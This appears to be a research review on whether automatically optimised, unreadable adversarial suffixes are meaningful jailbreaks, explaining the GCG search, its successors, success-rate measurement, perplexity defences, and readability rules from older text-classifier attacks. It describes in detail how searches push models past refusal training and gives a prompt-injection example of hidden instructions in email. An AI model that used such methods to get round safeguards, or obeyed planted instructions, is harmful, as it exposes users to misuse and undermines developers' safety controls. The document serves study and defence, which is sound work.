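# Are unreadable, automatically optimised prompts meaningful attacks on language models?

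## The prompts in question and the case against taking them seriously

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, found by a search algorithm, that a user adds to the end of a request to make a language model answer when it would normally refuse. Many look like nonsense, with pieces of words, stray brackets and punctuation in odd places. They became widely known in July 2023, and researchers have disagreed since then about how much they matter. Some see evidence of a real defect in the way developers make models safe, while others see a laboratory artefact that a simple filter removes and that few attackers would bother with.

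### How a model comes to refuse

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, written p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The probability of a longer reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. We can therefore calculate how likely a reply to a given prompt is to open with "Sure, here is" or with "I'm sorry", and an attacker can aim simply to make the first opening more likely.

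Developers train such a model in two stages. They first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Kolter, one of the researchers who made the suffixes famous, roughly estimates its size at ten trillion tokens in the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). After this stage the model continues text well but follows instructions badly. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is partly because internet text contains few pairs of instruction and answer. The developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on more specialised material: tasks phrased as instructions, human judgements about which outputs are better, and examples of refusal, such as a question about bomb-making answered with an apology. The model generalises from these examples to refusing harmful requests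 more broadly.

The result is an aligned model, in the narrow sense that it has been trained to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. Kolter thinks this training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model and only adds a tendency not to reveal it, which the right input can get around.

### Jailbreaks, planted text and access

A jailbreak is an input that gets an aligned model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand. Carlini and colleagues describe one in which the user claimed to be a researcher studying the harms of language models and asked ChatGPT for test cases of what a model should not say. This kind of jailbreak is called a fluent prompt because it reads as ordinary language, and anyone who reads it can understand the trick.

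In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will process, and the model follows them instead of the user's. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message containing a hidden instruction to disregard earlier instructions and display a malicious link. The user, who has asked for nothing improper, may click on it. Carlini and colleagues note that a user who is jailbreaking a chatbot has no need for stealth, whereas someone who plants text in other people's data may face stricter constraints.

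Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. An attacker with white-box access can use the model's weights, the numbers set during training, to estimate how changing any token would shift the probability of a chosen reply. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, like an ordinary customer of a commercial chatbot.

### The strings themselves

In the typical case the user's request stays in plain language and the search alters only what comes after it. Schematically, with a harmless request:

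`Write a rude poem about my neighbour [half a word][bracket][unrelated word][punctuation][code symbol][half a word] …`

The suffix in the best-known experiments was 20 tokens long. A search algorithm produced it by trying replacements for individual tokens and keeping those that made an agreeable reply more likely. The whole prompt counts as unreadable because a human reader finds no coherent meaning in the suffix.

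Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) brought these strings to public notice with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs white-box access, so they ran it on models whose weights anyone can download. They looked for universal prompts, single strings that work when attached to many different requests, and some of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights they had never seen. The day the paper came out, Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier in the week, and that the companies could block the particular strings in the paper. Somesh Jha, a security researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Google, called the work "a game changer".

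Zou and colleagues were alarmed because a company can block one string, but the search can produce another. Metz quotes Kolter as saying that there was "no obvious solution". On the project's web page, the team doubted that the behaviour "can ever be fully patched", because researchers had made little headway in ten years of work on analogous attacks against image-recognition systems. The team thought the nature of deep learning might make such attacks inevitable. Five months later Kolter said he did not think the companies had done much in response to the early warning beyond filtering out the exact string that had appeared in the press.

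The same people were not very worried about the immediate danger. Zou and colleagues published their method and code, arguing that any dedicated team would have found the method anyway and that publication added little harm for the time being because hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating widely. Matt Fredrikson, a co-author, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* that the direct harm from making a chatbot produce objectionable text "may not be especially severe". He worried more about future systems that act without human supervision.

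Researchers usually measure how well a suffix works by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden output. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable effort to carry out the request, which sometimes required human judgement. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of research on attacks against language models, object that many automated judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. Models also sometimes comply without the suffix, so Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, report the difference between the success rates with and without it. If a model complies with 10 of 100 improper requests without the suffix and 60 with it, the success rate is 60%, of which the suffix accounts for 50 percentage points.

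### Three senses of "meaningful"

An attack can exploit a weakness that is hard to repair and still not be very harmful, so the authors' two judgements are compatible. They answer separate questions, and "Is this a meaningful attack?" could mean any of three questions.

It might ask whether the prompt is a valid attack, an input on which the model breaks a rule it was meant to keep. To settle that, one needs the rule and the output, and it makes no difference who typed the prompt or why. It might ask about diagnostic value: what the attack reveals about the model beyond the single input. Or it might ask about practical threat, whether somebody would have reason and means to use the thing. That last question has no answer without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. (A passage in Zou and colleagues headed "Are the attacks meaningful?" takes up something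 else again, whether the strings contain anything a person can interpret.)

Researchers in the field have long distinguished diagnostic value from practical threat. Carlini and colleagues say that researchers study such inputs either to prepare for real adversaries or to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, and that their own work mostly has the second aim. They compare this to testing a self-driving car under hostile conditions, which engineers may want to do even if they do not believe anyone would try to make it crash. Rando and colleagues draw much the same distinction between security research and scientific understanding, and want researchers to state in each paper which of the two it is for.

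An attack can be valid without revealing a new vulnerability or posing much of a threat. Rando and colleagues consider the prompt "please repeat", followed by some harmful text. If the rule is that the model must never output such text, and the model repeats it, the attack is valid. But it reveals no new vulnerability, and it is hardly a threat, since whoever typed the prompt already had the text.

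The suffixes are harder to classify. In his December 2023 talk, Kolter asked ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, for a tutorial on hot-wiring a car. He said the model would always refuse the bare request. With a suffix attached, it wrote the tutorial on the first try, although he had warned the audience that the trick worked only about half the time. The attack was valid because the model had broken its rule. But Kolter played down the threat, conceding that he had no idea whether the instructions were right and that anyone could look the subject up online. He did think prompt injection was worth worrying about, where the model handles untrusted material on someone's behalf.

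A single demonstration like that leaves diagnostic value open, because it takes many strings to show whether they point to anything general. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports a test of 1,200 suffixes on 741 harmful requests. GCG had optimised each suffix against a single request on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Most of the suffixes also worked on other requests, though a suffix could count as working if it succeeded on as little as 2% of the set, or about 15 requests. That is a low bar, but the finding concerns how the model handles a class of inputs, and it would still be of interest if no criminal ever used a suffix.

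### The sceptical case

A sceptic about unreadable prompts can deny that they are meaningful in any of these senses. The fullest version of that position is a reconstruction from remarks scattered across separate papers. No single author need hold all of it, and some who supply a premise do not share the conclusion. It has four premises:

1. An unreadable prompt breaks the standard of readability that attacks on text systems should meet.
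2. It exploits a quirk of one model.
3. It is easy to detect.
4. Real attackers have cheaper means.

The readability premise counts against the prompts' validity, and the quirk premise counts against their diagnostic value. The other two premises, that the prompts are easy to detect and that attackers have easier methods, count against their practical threat. Someone could fully accept those two and still think the prompts are worth studying.

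The readability standard comes from research on text classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that altered text should count as a successful attack only if it fools the program, keeps the meaning of the original, stays grammatical, differs little from the original in its characters, and does not make a human reader suspect tampering. Zou and colleagues themselves remark that junk text is "hardly meaningful" as a way of breaking a text classifier. *GASP* (2024), which presents another method for generating suffixes, holds that successful jailbreak prompts should also be readable, because human moderators or automated detectors may flag unnatural ones. The sceptic concludes that an unreadable string is not a proper test of a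 language model, and that the model's response to it is no more a failure than a classifier's wrong label on random letters would be.

The quirk premise rests on how attackers make the strings. The search adjusts a suffix against the weights of a particular model until that model complies, so the suffix may fit only accidents of those weights. Meade and colleagues tested suffixes on 13 open models and found inconsistent transfer, meaning that a suffix did not reliably work on models other than the one used in the search. Suffixes made for either of two Llama 2 chat models, one larger than the other, failed on the other model. The sceptic argues that if this pattern is general, a working suffix is evidence about one model's weights and reveals little about safety training.

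One argument against taking these prompts seriously is that their unreadability makes them easy to detect. Detection relies on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. Ordinary prose scores low and nonsense usually scores high, so a filter can reject anything above a threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, built such a filter within weeks of the GCG paper, and it caught essentially every suffix they tested. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on protecting Google's models against planted text, similarly found that perplexity filtering worked extremely well against a search method whose output people cannot interpret, but poorly against readable attacks.

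The remaining premise is that attackers have easier options. Bullwinkel and colleagues belong to Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's products to find their weaknesses. Drawing on work with more than 100 products, they report that simple techniques often work as well as gradient-based methods such as GCG, and sometimes better. Gradient-based methods take a lot of computation and typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give. They quote an earlier study of real-world attacks: "real attackers don't compute gradients, they prompt engineer". Jain and colleagues point out that an attacker who does have the weights can more directly fine-tune the model to stop refusing. Bullwinkel and colleagues also observe that hand-written jailbreaks circulate far more widely on online forums than adversarial suffixes do, despite the attention researchers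 have given to GCG.

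## How the search works and why its output is unreadable

The sceptic says that a suffix is fitted to the quirks of one model and looks like nothing a person would write. Both features result from how the search builds the suffix. GCG needs a measure of how far the model is from complying and a procedure for changing the suffix to reduce it.

### What the search tries to lower

Take the harmless request used earlier, "Write a rude poem about my neighbour", and suppose that a model refuses it. The attacker chooses the opening of a reply that a willing model might give, say "Sure, here is a rude poem about my neighbour". Write y₁, …, yₕ for the tokens of this opening and x for everything the model receives, suffix included. GCG looks for a suffix that minimises the negative logarithm of the opening's probability, which researchers call the loss:

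L(x) = −log p(y₁, …, yₕ | x)

The loss falls as the opening becomes more likely. Using natural logarithms, the loss is about 13.8 when the model gives the opening a probability of one in a million, about 0.7 when the probability is one in two, and 0 when the opening is certain.

Zou and colleagues target only the opening of the reply because a model could comply in countless different words, and a complete target would fit only one request. They rely on the model to continue as it began. After "Sure, here is a rude poem about my neighbour", a poem is more likely than an apology. Carlini and colleagues had relied on the same tendency a month earlier. In their experiments, a model that began with abusive text continued it unaided. The opening repeats the request because a search that targeted only the word "Sure" could settle on a suffix that amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke", and the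 model would then tell a joke instead of writing the poem.

The attacker cannot type the opening into the model's reply. Chat software puts the user's message between fixed markers, and the marker that opens the model's turn comes after the suffix. This separation between the suffix and the reply makes the search harder than in some earlier work, where the attacker controlled the last tokens before the output.

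### One round of the search

Someone attacking an image classifier can brighten a pixel very slightly, see whether that helps, and go on in the same direction. Text offers no such small steps, because no token lies slightly to one side of "cat". The search has to jump from one token to another, and there are a great many jumps to choose from. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker can change a single token in 640,000 ways. Running the model on every one of them would take far too long, so GCG makes a shortlist:

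1. It calculates a gradient, which estimates for every position and every token how the loss would change if that token went there. To do this it treats each token as a row of 32,000 numbers, with a one in the token's own place and zeros everywhere else. Real inputs contain only ones and zeros, but the model's formulas also accept fractions, so calculus gives a slope for each entry. The estimated change from a swap is the new token's slope minus the old token's slope. One pass backwards through the model yields all 640,000 estimates.
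2. For each position it keeps the 256 tokens with the most promising slopes. That leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
3. It picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each resulting suffix and calculates the actual loss.
4. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and starts again.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 rounds, testing about 256,000 suffixes in total. The tests in step 3 matter because the gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change and is often wrong about a change as large as a token swap. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the true gradient with a predicted one. The prediction need not be exact, because the method uses it only to shortlist swaps and then chooses among them by their actual loss.

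To make a universal prompt, GCG sums the losses for several requests that share one suffix. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues found this more effective than starting with all the requests at once.

### Why nothing favours readable text

The loss includes the probability of the reply given the suffix, but not the probability of the suffix itself. GCG therefore doesn't favour an English sentence over a string of brackets and word fragments if both make the opening of the reply equally likely. An attacker who wants readable text has to optimise for it separately, as *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) does by adding weighted terms for fluency and stealth.

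This indifference leads to unreadable output because hardly any strings of tokens are readable. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take 32,000²⁰ forms, or about 10⁹⁰. If roughly 20 tokens are plausible at each step in ordinary prose, about 20²⁰ of those strings, or 10²⁶, are fluent, which is one in 10⁶⁴. The figure of 20 is only a guess, but even with 200 plausible tokens at each step the share would be one in 10⁴⁴. The imbalance is larger in newer models with bigger vocabularies. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) gives a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens for Gemma 3, a family of Google models, which allows some 10¹⁰⁸ strings of the same length.

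The count describes random draws. GCG does not draw at random, so it might still find readable suffixes if they lowered the loss much more than others. But it changes one token at a time, which makes it hard to keep text readable. On the same rough assumption, 20 tokens out of 32,000 would keep a sentence sensible at any given position. If the gradient is unrelated to whether a token makes sense, fewer than one in six of the 256-token shortlists would contain any of those 20. A search that began with a readable sentence would probably make it unreadable within a few rounds.

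Readable suffixes may also work. There are still about 10²⁶ fluent strings in the illustration, and GCG will have tested practically none of them. Its suffixes are unreadable because of how it searches, which isn't evidence that the model would resist a readable one.

### Older searches, and why their failure proved little

GCG's components already existed, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. HotFlip (Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2017) used the gradient over token choices to rank swaps in attacks on text classifiers. In 2019 Wallace and colleagues used a gradient-guided search to make universal triggers, strings that mislead a classifier on many inputs. AutoPrompt (Shin and colleagues, 2020) searched for prompts that would draw knowledge out of a language model. ARCA (Jones and colleagues, early 2023) searched for prompts that would produce a chosen output, such as the name of a US senator. Carlini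 and colleagues say that ARCA generalises HotFlip and the universal triggers method, and outperforms both. GCG looks like a small change from AutoPrompt. In each round, AutoPrompt picks one position and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions.

In June 2023, the month before GCG appeared, tests by Carlini and colleagues gave reason to think that safety training had defeated searches of this kind. They tried ARCA on Vicuna, an open chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA, and let it choose 30 tokens. To count as a success, the output only had to contain a chosen piece of abuse one to three tokens long. ARCA succeeded in 6% of cases when its tokens came before the user's question and 8% when they came after it. GBDA, a search that adjusts blends of tokens smoothly and turns them into real tokens at the end, managed 0% and 1%. On GPT-2, an older model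 without safety training, ARCA reached 67% and 84%. At least one of the few successes on Vicuna was unconvincing, because the model swore and then added that it was kidding.

The Vicuna results alone could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the searches were weak. Carlini and colleagues therefore wanted problems with known solutions. They took snippets of Wikipedia text, put many different token sequences in front of each, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. When there were too many possible sequences to try them all, they tried a million at random. For some snippets the next token hardly ever varied. GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", for example, but putting "The first name [" in front of "Barack" makes a closing bracket the natural continuation. The researchers chose continuations that occurred about once in a million tries and tested whether each search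 could find any sequence that produced them. The targets were harmless and brute force had already found at least one solution to every problem, so any failure meant that the search was too weak.

ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens as the brute-force solution needed, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

When such a search fails, it gives only weak evidence that no working prompt exists. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a working prompt exists and that none does, and then ARCA fails to find one. ARCA is certain to fail if there is no such prompt, but it would also fail about 89% of the time if there is one, so the probability that a prompt exists drops only from 50% to 47%. This assumes that ARCA's success rate on the GPT-2 problems carries over to an aligned model. Carlini and colleagues expected it to do worse there, in which case a failure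 would be even weaker evidence. A successful search proves that a working prompt exists, because the attacker can show it.

Carlini and colleagues also had some positive evidence that Vicuna's defences were weak. When they attacked four open models that accept pictures as well as text, tiny changes to the pixels produced abusive output every time. Unlike tokens, pixels can be changed in small steps, so the difficulty seemed to lie in searching through text rather than in the models' resistance. They conjectured that a better text search would succeed.

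### GCG and its successors

GCG confirmed the conjecture within weeks. Carlini and Nasr worked on both papers. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. Both searches used 20 tokens, 500 rounds and the same number of tests per round. In one experiment, the search controlled the whole prompt, and the model had to output an exact harmful string, 16 tokens long on average. In the others, the search added a suffix to a harmful request, and any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success.

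| Success rate in the tests of Zou and colleagues | Vicuna: AutoPrompt | Vicuna: GCG | Llama-2: AutoPrompt | Llama-2: GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| A separate suffix for each request | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| One suffix, on the 25 requests used in the search | 96% | 100% | 36% | 88% |
| The same suffix, on 100 new requests | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

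AutoPrompt dates from 2020 and still got Vicuna to comply with nearly everything, so much of the jump from ARCA's 6–8% may come from targeting an agreeable opening, which is easier to elicit than a particular term of abuse. When the model had to produce an exact string, an agreeable opening didn't help, and the better search made a large difference.

Llama-2 was harder to attack than Vicuna, and the two models were trained very differently. *TAO-Attack* (2026) notes that Llama-2-Chat went through several rounds of training against handwritten attacks, while Vicuna (a slightly later version) was trained on conversations that users had shared online. Oddly, a single suffix used for all requests did better on Llama-2 than suffixes optimised for each request. The universal figures come from only one suffix per model, so this result may be partly luck.

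Searches have kept improving since then. The broadest comparison is *Claudini* (2026), in which AI agents, mostly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wrote and tested new search algorithms. The researchers compared these with 33 published searches from 2019 to 2026. To isolate searching ability, they used random ten-token sequences as targets and gave every search 15 tokens and the same amount of computation. Averaged over five open models, the loss was 9.24 for AutoPrompt, 7.11 for ARCA, 4.43 for GCG and 1.85 for the agents' two best algorithms. On Llama-2, however, GCG with carefully tuned settings beat those two, with a loss of 3.05 against their 4.17 and 4.49.

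The agents' algorithms also worked on a more realistic task. The researchers planted an optimised string in the input of Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, and tried to make it answer "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. The best new algorithms succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best of the tuned older searches succeeded on 82%.

Yet searches still miss solutions that exist. Every problem with random targets in *Claudini* has one, because 15 tokens are enough to hold the ten target tokens and an instruction to repeat them. Only one agent, running GPT-5.5, exploited this by putting the target into the search's starting point.

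Dividing the search effort differently can greatly improve the results. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, left each GCG round unchanged but replaced one run of 500 rounds with ten runs of 30, then gave four of the resulting suffixes another 50 rounds each. They report that the success rate on Llama-2 rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, while the search time fell from 471 minutes to 195. If that is right, GCG often failed on Llama-2 because it searched in the wrong place. The absolute rates need some caution because the test prompt also told the model in plain words how to begin its answer, so the suffix was not solely responsible for the successes. A note to a supplementary table for another model also says that its standard deviations are placeholders, which casts doubt on the paper's error margins.

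Cakar and colleagues aimed to make the search faster. Like GBDA, their method lets each position hold a blend of tokens, which gradually narrows to a single token. A run took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for GCG on the same hardware, and they also report a higher success rate. But they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, a kind of scoring that Rando and colleagues object to.

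### From the opening to a harmful reply

A low loss means the model is likely to begin its response as the attacker wants. The loss does not measure the rest of the response.

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) examined what models wrote after the target opening. They ran GCG with the usual "Sure, here is" target on 50 harmful requests and four models, and counted an attack as successful only if the reply was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. They scored replies with an automated judge that they had checked against 800 replies they labelled by hand. GCG succeeded in only 11 to 17% of cases, depending on the model. In the poem example, a reply that announced the poem and stopped would be incomplete, and one that went on to praise the neighbour's lovely garden would be unfaithful. Gemma 2 refused outright in just 4% of cases, but 68% of its replies were unfaithful and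 17% were incomplete. Llama-2, an older model, refused 72% of the time. Other commonly used judges missed many of these failures, so the success rate they measured on Gemma 2 was nearly 40%, when the true rate was about 10%.

Zhu and colleagues found that a lower GCG loss reduced refusals but did not make attacks succeed more often, because incomplete and unfaithful replies took the refusals' place. They then simulated a perfect search, with a loss of zero, by writing the target opening into the model's reply themselves and letting the model continue. An ordinary chatbot user cannot do this. The refusals disappeared, but the attacks succeeded hardly more often than before.

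The contrast was even starker when Cakar and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-2 for only 200 rounds and scored the replies in several ways. Judged by the absence of refusal phrases, 76% of the attacks succeeded, but 39% of the requests passed the same test with no suffix. Two classifiers that looked for harmful content found none in any of the replies. When the researchers removed the internal signal that drives refusal from the model, the same classifiers rated 54% and 62% of the replies as harmful, so they could detect harmful content when it was present. The suffix's apparent gain of 37 points came entirely from replies that lacked the expected refusal phrases but were harmless, though a longer search might have done better.

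Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. For GCG on the same Llama-2 model, Zou and colleagues report 56% with a separate suffix for each request, Xiao and colleagues report 44% with one suffix for all requests, and Zhu and colleagues report 13%. The three teams also used different requests, prompts and judges, and nobody has worked out how much each of these differences contributes to the spread.

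The low figures do not show that the models are safe. Zhu and colleagues argue that "Sure, here is" is a bad target. Llama 3, for example, tends to start with "Here", and just dropping "Sure" gave a lower loss and more successes. They then selected openings for each model and request, looking for ones that the model produces readily and tends to follow with a full answer. GCG's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 13% to 55% under the same strict standard. When the search could write the whole prompt instead of just a suffix, the rate rose from 14% to 80%. So, at least on that model, the gap between how often it produced the opening and how often it gave a harmful answer came largely from the attackers' choice of opening. Even then, Zhu and colleagues note, no reply contained materially harmful information that was not already on the internet.

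## What earlier attacks on text classifiers had to preserve

The sceptic's premise that a meaningful attack must be readable applies a rule from research on text classifiers to chatbots. Researchers wanted altered text to stay readable partly to be sure that the classifier had made a real mistake, and partly so that nobody would notice the attack. Garbled text can meet the first aim without the second, because its correct answer may still be obvious.

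### Why the correct answer has to survive

Suppose a program correctly labels a film review as favourable or unfavourable, and an attacker edits the review so that the label changes. The new label is a mistake only if the original label is still correct for the edited review. If the attacker had rewritten a hostile review as a glowing one, the new label would be correct.

Someone therefore has to know the correct label of the altered text, and asking people about every text is slow. Researchers who attacked image classifiers didn't have to ask, because they changed the pixels so little that the picture looked the same. An altered photograph of a cat was still a photograph of a cat. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls this "label propagation", meaning that the known label of one image is applied to others very close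 to it.

Any change to a text is visible, and *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) points out that altering a single word can drastically change what a paragraph means. Attackers therefore tried to preserve the meaning, often by swapping words for near-synonyms, assuming that a review with the same meaning should get the same label. They checked the result with automatic measures instead of human judgement. According to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), early work mostly measured how much of the text had changed, and later work tried to measure how much the meaning had changed.

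In an example from Morris and colleagues, a classifier correctly labelled the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. When an attack changed "film" to "films", the classifier labelled it positive. The reviewer's advice is the same in both versions, so the classifier made a mistake and the attack was fair.

The other review calls a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". The classifier was 84% confident that this was negative. An attack replaced "hardly" with "just", and the classifier became almost certain that the review was positive. The two words are close in some uses, but many readers would take "just memorable" as milder criticism or even as praise, so the new label is no longer clearly wrong. Another swap changed the meaning more, turning a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier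 switched from positive to negative, which seems reasonable given the new wording.

### The four constraints

Morris and colleagues illustrated their four constraints on altered text by changing a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Semantics: the text keeps its meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality: the change adds no errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
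| Overlap: few characters change | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion: the text looks unmodified | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

The last line is grammatical enough for casual speech, but Shakespeare never wrote "gonna", so a reader may suspect tampering.

Of the four constraints, only the semantic one is meant to protect the correct label, and it does so only approximately. Morris and colleagues imagine a program that distinguishes Modern from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label, while a line altered to mention a winter's day has a new meaning but is still Early Modern English. The other three constraints mainly concern how the text looks. A hostile review with spelling mistakes is still hostile, unless the mistakes make it unintelligible.

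The sceptic's standard comes from Morris and colleagues, but they do not impose all of it on every attack. Their summary suggests less flexibility, but in the body of the paper the constraints depend on the setting. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs good grammar, while a person distributing an illegal PDF does not have to avoid suspicion, because the readers know the file has been altered and do not care as long as they can read it.

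### How well the leading attacks met them

Morris and colleagues then tested two leading attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which swap words for near-synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. Both attacks were presented as preserving meaning and grammar.

To test the semantic constraint, the team hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Ten people per example compared the original and altered texts and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The team required an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler scored 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. Many earlier studies had instead asked how similar the two texts were, which inflates the scores of this kind of attack because people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words.

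An automatic grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's, or 38% overall. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "can't compares". In another survey, workers read a mixture of real film reviews and TextFooler's versions and judged which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They flagged 57% of the altered reviews and 19% of the real ones.

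The team then built a stricter attack, TFAdjusted, which uses TextFooler's search but rejects any swap that adds a grammatical error or falls below a threshold of similarity in meaning. They used further surveys to set the thresholds so that people would, on average, agree that the meaning was preserved. On five datasets, TFAdjusted succeeded on 5 to 15% of the texts, compared with 85 to 95% for TextFooler.

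Nearly all of this fall came from the requirement to keep the meaning. On short film reviews, TFAdjusted's success rate was 10.6%. Without the grammar check it rose only to 11.6%, but without the threshold on the similarity of swapped words it rose to 52.9%. A strict threshold also excludes some swaps that keep the meaning, so the fall doesn't show that the classifier was right to change its answer in most of TextFooler's successes. For example, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which hardly alters the reviewer's verdict, and the classifier went from 99% negative to 87% positive. TFAdjusted found no successful attack on that review.

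The choice of constraints also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than GeneticAttack, but when Morris and colleagues applied the same constraints to both, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better. TextFooler's higher rate was therefore due to its looser constraints.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger human study, with 378 participants and nine attacks. All nine attacks replaced words and targeted programs that classify short film or business reviews as positive or negative. Each participant first read five altered texts and five unrelated originals in mixed order. For each text, they chose the sentiment, judged the grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then tried to pick out the changed words in four more altered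 texts, knowing how many words had changed, and finally compared those texts with their originals.

Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts, so the alterations account for a drop of about 17 percentage points. Dyrmishi and colleagues stress a larger figure, that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class, but this doesn't subtract the 11% of originals that people also mislabelled. Accuracy varied widely between attacks. Participants chose the correct label just 55% of the time for BAE and CLARE. For four other attacks the rate was 84 to 88%, which was not statistically different from the rate for the originals.

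TextFooler was among those four, at 86%, although people in both studies gave it mediocre ratings for preserving meaning. Both findings can be right because the correct label depends on only part of a text's meaning. A review can lose much of its detail and still be clearly negative. An attack that breaks the semantic constraint can therefore still expose a real mistake, as long as the correct label stays the same.

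People noticed the alterations more often than they were misled about the sentiment. They suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals. When they knew how many words had changed, they identified 52% of the changed words. Suspicion rose with the number of changes, and the researchers had deliberately balanced lightly and heavily altered texts, so these figures may not hold for the attacks' usual output.

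Dyrmishi and colleagues report puzzling results on grammar. Participants who compared altered texts with their originals said that 41% had gained errors. Yet people saw errors more often in texts they took for human writing than in texts they found suspicious, and they saw fewer errors the more words an attack had changed. These last two results may be reversed, because the questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar and the analysis may have counted a "yes" as an error. If so, bad grammar did make people suspicious, as one would expect.

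Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that human perception matters because fake news, hate speech and phishing emails still have to work on people after they get past a filter. A phishing email in awkward English may get through without deceiving its reader. They make an exception for attacks on systems that neither involve nor affect people, and say the right criteria depend on the threat model.

### Attacks that added nonsense

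Researchers had never applied these rules uniformly. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), notes that many attacks produced invalid words and faulty syntax, and accepts this only when the aim is to make models more robust. It adds that few of the attacks it covers took care to keep the correct output the same. The meaning of "imperceptible" also varied. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes attacks meant to keep the text's appearance from those meant to keep its meaning.

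Some well-known attacks added text instead of replacing it. They kept every word of the original in place, whereas a clumsy word swap can leave a text without a clear correct label.

In 2017, Jia and Liang attacked systems that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. They added text to the end of the paragraph and counted the result as valid if a person would still give the original answer. Their main attack, AddSent, added a grammatical sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For example, if the question is which city Tesla moved to in 1880, a sentence about somebody called Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881 should not change the answer.

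Another version, AddAny, ignored grammar. It began with ten common words and replaced them one at a time with other common words or words from the question, to make the system's answer as wrong as possible. Jia and Liang call the results "gibberish". To check that the gibberish was fair, they read 100 cases in which a system had failed, and found none where the added words contradicted the correct answer. In the same check on AddSent, they found one sentence that could pass for an answer, because the attack had only replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

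Jia and Liang scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct one. The average across four systems fell from 75.7 to 31.3 when they added sentences (AddSent) and to 6.7 when they added gibberish (AddAny). The systems made real mistakes on text that no reader would take for normal prose, so an attack can be both unreadable and valid even by the standards of this older research.

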